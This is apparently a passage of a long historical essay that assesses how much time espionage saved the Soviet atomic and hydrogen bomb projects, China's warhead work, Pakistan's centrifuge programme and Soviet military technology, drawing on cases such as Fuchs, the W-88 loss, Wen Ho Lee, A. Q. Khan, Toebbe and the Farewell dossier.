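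Stalin ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Kurchatov read the stolen MAUD report that autumn and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But on this point the report confirmed a calculation that two of them, Yakov Zel'dovich and Yuli Khariton, had made in 1941, which showed that 10 kilograms would be enough for a bomb. They had started from an article that Peierls published openly in 1940, and the German invasion had kept their own paper out of print.

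Other papers changed the direction of Soviet work. Kurchatov called the material on isotope separation the most valuable part in a memorandum that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in October 2025. Isotope separation means extracting the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. According to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025), the papers recommended diffusion through a membrane with tiny holes, which surprised Soviet physicists, who had been working only on centrifuges. It is less clear how much time this saved. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and it later went back to centrifuges. But the Americans had also given up on centrifuges during the war, so sticking with them might have gone worse.

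The most useful technical warning was probably that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, the simplest design, in which an explosive charge shoots one piece of material into another. Plutonium from a reactor contains atoms that split by themselves and release neutrons. These would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos discovered this in 1944 and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core much faster. Soviet scientists had no plutonium samples to analyse, so the problem was new to them when they learned of it from Fuchs, according to Holloway. Without the warning, they might have kept planning a plutonium gun until their own reactors produced enough material to show that it would fail.

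Beria feared disinformation, so it helped that Moscow had more than one spy at Los Alamos. Fuchs and Hall each described the implosion bomb without knowing that the other was spying, so their agreement made a deliberate American deception much less likely. Soviet physicists also did their own calculations. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina argue in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025) that the intelligence would have been useless without that work. Checking took time, so a stolen result could not save all the time the Americans had spent getting it.

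Kurchatov also had to hide where his information came from. Many of his colleagues believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. His reputation for brilliant intuition often rested on stolen reports. Khariton, who ran the new weapons laboratory from 1946, was one of the few who saw some of the material.

By then Soviet scientists could design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful one of their own. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb first because they were under pressure to be quick. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that Beria insisted on an exact copy. Both accounts may be true, since the pressure came from Beria. The Americans had already shown that their design worked, and the Soviet scientists were afraid of what would happen if theirs failed. According to one story,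 Beria had a list of who would be shot and who would go to prison. Nobody ever found such a list, and Holloway doubts it existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

### Estimates of the time saved

The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1951 report estimated that the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. It attributed this to Fuchs, Greenglass, Nunn May and Pontecorvo, but the committee's staff had no access to Soviet records.

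Holloway interviewed Khariton and other leading participants in the Soviet project and visited their laboratory. His estimate of the time saved is usually quoted as one to two years, although the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported it more loosely as "months or even years". He reasons that the Soviet Union had built a strong community of physicists before the war, who could understand the intelligence and could have continued more slowly without it.

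Other estimates are similar. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) say in *The H-Bomb* that Fuchs's information is thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or perhaps two years. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that all the Western scientists who spied saved it about two years in total. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, estimate that the intelligence saved about a year. None of these three sources explains how it reached its number, and some may repeat earlier estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

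According to Carr, Khariton wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and even suggested a medal. But he objected when Soviet intelligence veterans began to claim the bomb as their own achievement. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. These positions are compatible, because someone who receives a good design still has to build the bomb. Khariton naturally wanted credit for his scientists, as the veterans did for their agents.

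### Why uranium may have set the date

The main argument that the secrets saved less time is that a bomb needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) as well as a design. Spies could pass on drawings of a plant and tiny samples of its product, but the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium and build the plants.

Kurchatov started with 20 kilograms of uranium. In July 1943 he told the government that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons by 1945. In September 1944, after a month studying 3,000 new pages of intelligence, he wrote to Beria that Soviet work was still completely unsatisfactory, especially on raw materials and isotope separation. In August 1945 the Soviet Union still did not know where it would get its uranium. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory, therefore concludes that even an earlier decision to speed up the project would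 hardly have produced the bomb any sooner.

In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in their occupation zone in Germany, and mining took up much of the bomb project's labour. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the project in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and similar places. Most of the others worked in construction.

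Making plutonium was slow too. Serious problems shut down the first production reactor for a year. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, Chernyshev reports, while American reactors had produced about 950. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms, so four months after their first test the Soviets had enough for about three more bombs. This suggests that they tested the first one almost as soon as they had the plutonium for it.

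Suppose one team works on the design while another produces plutonium. A test has to wait for both, so the slower team sets the date, which limits the value of a stolen design. The dates below are invented, except that of the actual test, in the middle of 1949.

| Scenario | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Earliest test | Time the spies saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spies | January 1948 | July 1949 | July 1949 | – |
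| Without them, design takes one year longer | January 1949 | July 1949 | July 1949 | None |
| Without them, design takes three years longer | January 1951 | July 1949 | January 1951 | 1½ years |
| Without them, both take one year longer | January 1949 | July 1950 | July 1950 | 1 year |

In the second row, the spies save the designers a year of work but don't bring the test forward, because even with a finished design, the bomb would have had to wait for plutonium. In the third row, they save the designers three years but bring the test forward by only a year and a half. The last row accounts for the information spies also passed on about producing uranium and plutonium.

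There is fairly good evidence that producing plutonium took longer than designing the bomb in the actual Soviet program. The disagreement is about how long the design would have taken without the spies, and the uranium argument is weaker on that question. Soviet scientists started their first experimental reactor in December 1946, so they could hardly have discovered the problem with reactor-made plutonium before 1947. They would then have had to develop implosion themselves, which took Los Alamos about a year with a much larger number of experienced people. According to Chernyshev, the main Soviet institutes had only about 140 physicists working on nuclear questions at the end of 1945.

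The Soviet-designed bomb of 1951 is another rough guide to how long the Soviets would have taken without the spies. Its designers had learned from the American bomb, but copying that bomb had also taken time they could have spent on their own. Holloway thinks the Soviets would have first built a uranium gun bomb, which doesn't need implosion, if they had had the uranium, but they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A first test in 1950 or 1951 therefore seems plausible without the spies, which would be a saving of one to two years. A much larger saving is hard to reconcile with how good Soviet physicists were, and a saving of only a few months would require them to have solved implosion very quickly.

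### The Smyth Report and German uranium

The American government published some of the information itself. Within days of bombing Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It outlined how the Americans had separated uranium and produced plutonium, but left out implosion. Groves approved the report partly because he hoped one authorised account would make it easier to stop thousands of former workers from revealing more. In 1946 the Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

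Any engineer in the Soviet program could read the Smyth Report, while few people were able to see the stolen papers. The report served as an introduction to the subject and a checklist of problems to solve. It came out just as the program was expanding, so it could have replaced much of what the spies had supplied about the general choice of methods. The spies had told Kurchatov about those methods earlier, but for most of that time he had little uranium to use them on. The spies deserve more credit for supplying what the report omitted, including the problem with plutonium, the implosion design and the details of particular plants.

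The news of Hiroshima probably mattered more than either. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin had known about the American project from his spies for years, but he did not make the bomb the country's top priority until 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, when he set up a special committee under Beria.

Germany supplied uranium, which spies could not. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues think the intelligence saved the same amount of time on the whole bomb, but saving a year on the reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year. Groves had tried to keep the Soviets from getting German uranium. American troops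 removed about 1,000 tons from the future Soviet zone, and American bombers hit the plant that had made uranium metal for the German project.

The Soviet Union also took about 200 specialists from Germany. The most important was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped produce uranium metal for Soviet reactors and became a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test. German help sped up the Soviet bomb but was not essential, according to Pavel Oleynikov, a specialist in the Russian nuclear program quoted in The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2024). The Joint Committee could not have known in 1951 how much of the Soviet progress was due to Riehl or the hidden uranium.

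### Did Fuchs give away the hydrogen bomb?

Fuchs had also attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the "Super", an early plan for a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until the deuterium nuclei there began to fuse. The reaction would then spread along the cylinder. News of Fuchs's spying helped persuade President Truman to order an all-out hydrogen bomb program in 1950.

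The physicist Hans Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, wrote that the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had followed Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb. In a classified history of 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained and published, he explained that calculations made in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 plan for the bomb, known as the Super, to be wrong. The Super needed enormous amounts of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, to ignite. Even then, its deuterium fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. The solution came only in 1951, five years after Fuchs had left Los Alamos, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam realised that an atomic bomb could strongly compress the fuel before it burned.

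Bethe was right that the design Fuchs gave the Soviets would fail, but Soviet records show that it contained more of the eventual answer than he suggested. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that Fuchs gave the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov a more advanced plan for the Super in London on 13 March 1948. An opaque casing trapped radiation from the atomic bomb, and the radiation compressed a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. This was close to part of Teller and Ulam's later idea. But the capsule was only meant to ignite the long cylinder of fuel. Nobody had found a way to compress that fuel, and the papers did not show that it would burn.

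The papers had their clearest effect on the Soviet government. Stalin and Beria had Russian translations by 20 April 1948 and took them as evidence that the Americans were making major advances. In June the government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and set up a new group of theorists under Igor Tamm. One member, Andrei Sakharov, was not allowed to see the intelligence. That autumn he thought of a different design, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which became the basis of the first thermonuclear weapon the Soviet Union tested. Fuchs may therefore have sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb by alarming Stalin, even though his design did not work. Moscow had also received details of the Super from other sources in 1945.

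Soviet secrecy reduced the value of the stolen data. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see intelligence on how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Officials refused to show Tamm the documents, but sent him the numbers on 27 April without naming the source. An American journal had published similar data twelve days earlier. The figures greatly strengthened the case for a fuel containing lithium, which Tamm's colleague Vitaly Ginzburg had already proposed. In this case the theft saved Tamm's group very little time compared with reading the journal.

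Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets could have learned the key idea from American fallout instead. The first full test of the Teller–Ulam design, in November 1952, scattered unusual heavy elements that could have formed only if the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe thought that Soviet scientists could have worked this out and would then have needed about three years to test such a bomb themselves, which they did in 1955. British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the idea in debris that the United States had given them from that Soviet test. Hirsch and Mathews found no proof that the Soviets had done the same with the American debris.

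## Official damage assessments of later nuclear espionage

After the war, the United States corrected some of the mistakes that had let Soviet spies into the Manhattan Project and vetted atomic workers more strictly. Nobody has since identified a spy at an American weapons laboratory with access as broad as Fuchs's. This may be because vetting improved or because the best-placed spies are still unknown.

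The American government discovered some of the publicly known losses much faster than others. In the late 1970s China obtained design information on the W-70, a warhead for short-range missiles, and American officials found out within months. In 1985 Peter Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, told Chinese scientists classified details about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions, but he did not plead guilty until 1997. The most serious known loss involved the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The government learned of the loss in 1995 and has never established who was responsible.

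### How analysts assess the damage

A damage assessment is easiest when investigators have caught a spy. They can list the documents the spy handled and, often as part of a plea bargain, ask what the spy passed on. American officials had not caught a spy in the W-88 case, so they had to use what they knew about Chinese weapons to infer what information China had obtained.

In February 1999 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave this task to Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programs. Walpole's team came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies, and included weapons designers from the national laboratories. The team searched China's nuclear program for places where American information had played a part. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Walpole told them to distinguish what they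 knew, what they did not know and what they could not know, and to separate judgments based on evidence from speculation based on experience.

The source of a design idea is hard to trace because it can reach another country by several routes. If a Chinese test suggests a compact warhead that resembles an American one, a spy could have passed on the idea, a scientist could have revealed it by accident at a conference, or an American reference book could have printed it. Chinese physicists could also have found it themselves, since they were solving the same problem. How much a stolen idea helped also depends on how good China's own designers were. Historians of the Soviet bomb can read Kurchatov's memoranda on the stolen papers, but no comparable Chinese files are public.

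Walpole's team concluded that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons, by steering its designers towards promising approaches and away from poor ones. They could not say how much espionage had contributed compared with publications, contacts with foreign scientists, leaks to the press, declassified documents and China's own research. They saw no sign that the espionage had yet led China to modernise its deployed nuclear forces. The team therefore did not estimate the size of the acceleration, whereas the Joint Committee had done so for the Soviet bomb in 1951.

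A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read the assessment, questioned Walpole's team and agreed with the assessment. The panel included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Its agreement makes it less likely that the team misread the evidence, but the panel did not conduct its own investigation.

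### The walk-in and the W-88

The W-88 is the warhead on Trident missiles carried by American submarines. Its small, tapered shape fits inside a slender reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. China's long-range missiles of the 1990s carried large warheads comparable to American ones of the 1950s. Most of these missiles were in fixed silos that an enemy could target. A lighter warhead would let China put missiles on trucks and submarines, which are much harder to find.

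China conducted nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, and some American analysts suspected that it was testing small warheads based on stolen designs. In 1995 a walk-in, meaning someone who approaches an intelligence service unasked, gave the CIA a 1988 Chinese document marked "Secret". It contained specific design information on the W-88 and technical information on other American warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, but its analysts still concluded that the document contained real American design information.

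Nobody has publicly explained why a spy service would reveal its own success. A planted document can still contain genuine secrets, and American weapons experts could check the W-88 details against the real design, but that comparison could not show who had supplied them or when. The document is therefore good evidence that China had the information by 1988, but it does little to establish how China got it. If the date is right, the theft went unnoticed for at least seven years.

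### The Cox report and its critics

A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox made the W-88 loss widely known. Congress had set up the committee in June 1998 to investigate Chinese launches of American satellites, and its staff heard about the W-88 only in mid-October. The committee held hearings on the W-88 in November and December. Committee member John Spratt wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the record on the W-88 was much thinner than the one on the satellite companies.

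The public version of the report came out in May 1999. Its chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on intercontinental missiles. The committee judged that this had saved China "years of effort and resources", because Chinese designers received ideas known to work and avoided unproductive approaches. It also thought that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated the weapons laboratories and were still there.

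The committee's main argument that China could not have developed advanced warheads independently was that it had conducted too few nuclear tests. China conducted 45 between 1964 and 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. The comparison is suggestive, but countries also test to check old weapons, study the effects of explosions or try out many competing designs, so the American total does not show how many tests a modern warhead needs. The committee admitted that it did not know how capable China's designers were or everything they had obtained.

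In *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University argued that the committee had gone far beyond its evidence. They complained that it gave almost no public support for its claims except the walk-in's document. In the chapter on nuclear weapons, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos during the war, pointed out that the intelligence agencies did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. Without them, he thought it extremely improbable that China could copy a particular warhead, and more plausible that it could use the information to improve its own designs. China had tested a device that possibly used principles similar to the W-88's, but experts believed it was larger and not remotely a copy.

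Panofsky also argued that no country would deploy a new type of warhead without testing it, and China had stopped testing in 1996. This is a good argument about warheads designed after that date, but it is much weaker for the designs China tested between 1992 and 1996, because the walk-in's document suggests that Chinese scientists already had the W-88 information by then.

The critics were on firmer ground about the neutron bomb, a weapon that produces more radiation and less blast. The W-70 had a neutron version, and the committee treated its theft as a major loss. But China tested a neutron bomb in 1988 and never deployed it. The United States withdrew its own after it became widely accepted that they had little military use. (The committee wrongly stated that the United States had never deployed one.)

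Some of the dispute was about how much the loss harmed the United States, rather than how much China gained. Panofsky argued that even in the worst case, the loss of W-88 information would matter little militarily to the United States. China had about twenty missiles that could reach America, and mobile ones might make a crisis safer, because China would feel less pressure to fire them before losing them. Even if he was right, the information could still have been very valuable to China. Walpole's team had found that China's main aim was a force that could survive an attack, and that American information had made an important contribution to that aim, whether or not it came from spies.

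President Clinton said in April 1999 that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2000). He was describing deployed weapons, while the Cox committee was mostly worried about weapons that China had not yet deployed. China did deploy mobile intercontinental missiles in the following decade, and by 2015 the Pentagon reported that some of its silo missiles carried several warheads each. The committee was right about the direction of China's program, but these deployments do not show how much the stolen information helped. The intelligence agencies' finding that it sped up China's weapons development by an unknown amount still fits the public evidence better than the claim that it saved "years".

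### The case against Wen Ho Lee

While officials argued about what China had gained, the FBI was investigating Wen Ho Lee for the theft. Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist, worked at Los Alamos on weapons codes, the computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In 1995 the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, had asked a panel of scientists to assess China's progress, and the panel had found a limited compromise of classified data. The department then carried out its own inquiry and in May 1996 gave the FBI a report that called Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who had also worked at the laboratory, "the most logical suspects".

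The Justice Department later had a federal prosecutor, Randy Bellows, lead a review of the investigation. His group, the Attorney General's Review Team, found that the Energy Department had seriously misrepresented the basis of the case and had encouraged the FBI to look only at the Lees. The FBI had not checked the department's reasoning, and it still did not notice the mistake in September 1997, when a CIA assessment could have revealed it.

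Investigators had real grounds to suspect Lee. The FBI had first investigated him from 1982 to 1984, after he telephoned a scientist suspected in another Chinese espionage case. It never formally reported its findings to the Energy Department, although the department might have revoked his clearance because of them. But this history was weak evidence that Lee had taken the W-88 information. The design data had gone to several laboratories, factories, the Defense Department and its contractors, so many people could have leaked it. Investigators had looked for a suspect at Los Alamos before they had good evidence that the information came from there.

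They also handled their suspect badly. The investigation was for much of its duration the lowest-priority counterintelligence case in the FBI's Albuquerque office. The bureau at first wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so that he would not realise he was a suspect. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that it should no longer leave Lee in place for the bureau's sake, but the department did not act until December 1998. Meanwhile, Lee could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents and use the division's classified computers, and nobody was monitoring him.

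In March 1999 Lee agreed to a search of his office. Investigators found that he had moved classified weapons codes to an unclassified computer system and copied them to portable tapes. He made at least one of the tapes in 1997, while the FBI was investigating him. The review team concluded that the FBI could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996, and perhaps from 1994.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling and keeping classified information. Many carried a possible life sentence because prosecutors alleged that he had intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. They did not charge him with giving anything to China or anyone else. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted that he had given inaccurate testimony about Lee's supposed deceptions.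 The next month Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served, apologised to him for the unfair way the executive branch had held him in custody, and said that senior officials had embarrassed the whole nation.

Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and thrown the missing ones away. Experts disagree about what the tapes would have been worth to China. The review team described their contents as some of the country's most prized nuclear secrets. Panofsky thought the codes would be hard for outsiders to interpret and would not be enough to produce a new warhead.

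The FBI spent years on a theft it could not connect to Lee and missed a serious security breach that he was committing. Its focus on him also delayed the search for other sources. In September 1999, four years after the walk-in, the FBI widened the investigation to the Defense Department and its contractors. Nobody has been charged with passing the W-88 information. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that officials had singled Lee out because he was ethnically Chinese. The review team rejected the charge of racial bias but agreed that the inquiry had settled on the Lees without good reason.

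The W-88 affair complicates any count of spies. A list of convictions would include Lee, who did not admit to espionage, and leave out whoever gave China the information.

### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Governments often share classified information with private companies that need it for their work. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained such information from FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm he joined in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany to enrich uranium for power stations.

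Urenco used gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. The same machines can enrich uranium further for use in bombs, so the three governments had classified the designs. Khan had only a limited clearance, but he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German documents on a more advanced centrifuge. His employer relaxed the limits on his access because it needed someone who knew both the languages and the metallurgy.

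India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister later that year to offer his help. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, grew suspicious after seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Dutch officials also became worried, and in October 1975 the firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan in December and did not return to the job. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to get more secrets by writing to former colleagues. An appeal court overturned the conviction because the summons had not been properly served.

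The Dutch became suspicious of Khan much faster than the Americans had of Fuchs, but this helped them little because he had already seen the designs and was free to leave. He also knew which companies supplied Urenco's parts, and Pakistan went on to buy components and materials from many of them. The designs he took were for machines that make fissile material, and a shortage of that material had delayed the Soviet bomb.

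Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It had started work on enrichment before Khan came home, and he brought practical experience as well as documents, so it is hard to tell how many years the stolen designs saved. They probably saved Pakistan more time than the W-88 information saved China, which already had thermonuclear weapons and decades of experience. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and confessed to this on television in 2004. A damage assessment made when he left Amsterdam would not have included those sales.

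Khan's theft counts as a failure of classification, even though his workplace was commercial. Trade secret owners would recognise most of what went wrong, including a trusted employee with useful skills, loose control of documents, and a colleague's warning that led only to Khan's transfer.

### Jonathan Toebbe and the buyer who told the FBI

Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer with a top secret clearance, worked on nuclear reactors for submarines. In April 2020 he mailed a package of restricted documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. Nobody at his workplace had noticed him collecting the material. He later told the people he thought were his buyers that he had taken it past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years.

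The foreign government gave the package to the FBI that December. Prosecutors never named the country, but the *New York Times* identified it in 2022 as Brazil. FBI agents posed as its representatives, wrote to Toebbe by encrypted email and paid him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. He left memory cards in places the agents had chosen, once hiding a card inside half a peanut butter sandwich. His wife, Diana, acted as lookout at some of these deliveries, according to Space War's *Wife of US nuclear engineer pleads guilty in sub secrets plot* (2022).

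The FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe and his wife in October 2021. Both pleaded guilty, but a judge rejected the agreed sentences as too light, and they had to enter new pleas, as Raby reported in *Navy nuclear engineer and wife plead guilty in submarine spy case* (2022). In November 2022 the judge sentenced Toebbe to more than 19 years in prison and his wife to more than 21.

No foreign state is known to have gained anything from Toebbe's documents. The security failure was still serious, because he got past the controls at work and the government found out only through the country he had approached. If he had written to Russia or China, probably no one would have told the FBI. Like many insiders, Toebbe was clumsy at finding a buyer. He had no contact with a spy service and mailed his secrets abroad unsolicited. Volunteers who choose their buyers better are less likely to appear in court records.

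### The accusation against Zhang Youxia

In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that General Zhang Youxia, China's most senior officer, had been accused of leaking information about the country's nuclear weapons to the United States and of taking bribes. The story, summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), relied on people familiar with a closed briefing for senior officers.

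There are good reasons to doubt the allegation that Zhang Youxia leaked nuclear secrets. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, warned in *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli case* (2026) that what officials tell each other in briefings is not always what happened. Most of the experts surveyed for *Making sense of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg, 2026) thought that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had mainly wanted to remove a powerful rival. When the Communist Party expelled Zhang in September, the official announcement accused him of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes, and said his case had been referred to military prosecutors. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) mentions no leak of nuclear secrets. That omission is weak evidence of his innocence, since China might well want to hide such a loss, but without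 better evidence the case should not count as a known penetration.

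## What Soviet and East German intelligence files record about theft from companies

A spy service records stolen items when it receives them, so its files can include thefts the owners never noticed, whereas prosecutors open a file only after someone notices a loss. A service's own records are therefore the best evidence about thefts from companies, just as the KGB files Vassiliev copied were for the bomb project. Two large sets of such records have reached outsiders. A KGB officer passed one to France in the early 1980s, and the other is an East German database that survived the fall of the regime.

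### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected Western science and technology. He evaluated the material sent home by its officers abroad, who were known as Line X. He volunteered to work for French intelligence, which called him Farewell, and photographed 4,000 KGB documents. In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him.

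Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy for the National Security Council, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that American officials had known very little about the KGB's campaign. In the early 1970s American intelligence agencies had no instructions to look for technology theft and few sources, if any, who could have reported it. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected an organised effort because of how Soviet visitors behaved. One guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, and about a third of a 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. But the officials in charge replied that there was no evidence.

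Vetrov's papers named more than 200 Line X officers in the West and gave more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. As with the atomic spies, the breakthrough came from inside Soviet intelligence rather than from the victims' own security. The KGB discovered what Vetrov had done while investigating him for killing a fellow officer, and executed him in 1983.

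### The Military-Industrial Commission's list

The fullest public account of the Soviet program is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the head of the agency's analysts, hinted in a covering letter that the recipient might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). The study does not name Vetrov, but its figures are of the kind he supplied.

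The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. Design bureaus in 12 defence industries told it which Western documents and equipment they wanted. The commission turned the requests into a list of requirements, often with a priority and a maximum price, and assigned each one to the KGB, the GRU, an East European service or a civilian body such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade. One requirement, assigned to the KGB, was for technical documents on three models of IBM computer. Another was for memory components for a cruise missile computer, with 170,000 rubles set aside. Some requirements named the firm, or even the person, that had the item.

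In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and its collectors wholly or partly met about a third of them each year. Weiss gives a much higher figure for Line X, between two-thirds and three-quarters, possibly because he counted over a longer period. Unmet requirements stayed on the list, so if collectors met a third of the outstanding ones each year, they would have met about 70 percent of any one year's list after three years. Neither source explains the difference, and the lower figure is safer to use because it at least refers to a definite period.

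The collectors sent home about 100,000 documents a year. The numbers below are calculated from the shares in the Office of the Secretary of Defense study.

| Type of document | Approximate number a year |
|---|---|
| Classified | 10,000 |
| Unclassified, but under corporate, export or other government control | 9,000–18,000 |
| Unclassified and uncontrolled | 72,000–81,000 |

The middle row includes trade secrets, but also papers that a company might have willingly sold if export law had allowed it. The collectors obtained about as many classified documents as controlled ones, but nobody knows how many of each existed, so the similar counts do not show that the two defences were equally easy to get past. The requests also came from weapons designers, who had more use for classified papers than a Soviet carmaker would have had.

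Most of the material the spies collected was open. Neither government classification nor company secrecy applied to it, so neither had failed. NASA was Soviet engineers' most important source of unclassified aerospace information, through its own documents and studies it had paid contractors to write. *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a French official who read Vetrov's papers and thought it absurd that the spies were getting their information largely from open sources.

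The more valuable items were harder to get. Soviet officials rated 5 to 10 percent of the requirements met in 1976–80 as the most significant for military research, and intelligence services met about 90 percent of those. American defence contractors had the government's controls as well as their own, and the Soviets regarded them as difficult targets. They got around this partly by relying on East European services, which seemed less threatening, and partly by looking for American technology in foreign subsidiaries and partner firms. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, spied for Poland from 1978 to 1981. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker MBB, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984. Thefts like these were at least partly failures of classification, because such firms held government secrets as well as their own.

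A second Soviet program bought manufacturing equipment in bulk, often through dummy companies. In about ten years, it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. Many of these purchases broke export law, but buying a machine under a false name is not trade secret theft, even if the manufacturer would never knowingly have sold it to the Soviet Union.

### Did the Soviet figures exaggerate?

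The defence ministries estimated that they saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter were one of the biggest successes, saving an estimated five years and 35 million rubles. The people who made these estimates had good reason to make them high, because the ministries had asked for the material, the spies wanted credit for delivering it, and the commission reported the totals to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

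The Office of the Secretary of Defense study acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but judged these figures conservative because they probably left out savings on capital costs. That is only a partial answer, since managers could still have exaggerated the savings they did report. The American government also had an interest in large numbers, because it wanted companies and allies to tighten their controls. Even so, the study found that Soviet military researchers used only about 20 percent of the documents and half of the equipment. It also found that Western technology made Soviet weapons more sophisticated, but the basic time needed to field them stayed about the same. As with the Soviet bomb, saving the designers time did not necessarily mean the weapon was finished sooner.

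The state of Soviet computing provides a rough check from outside the intelligence services. The American study estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. But Weiss reports that Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The two estimates may refer to different dates or products. Both could also be right if copying worked for a while and then stopped working. Soviet engineers had made a version of Intel's 8080A chip that kept part of its name. By 1985 a newer chip could have hundreds of thousands of connections to trace, and the study predicted that copying would slow and the gap would widen.

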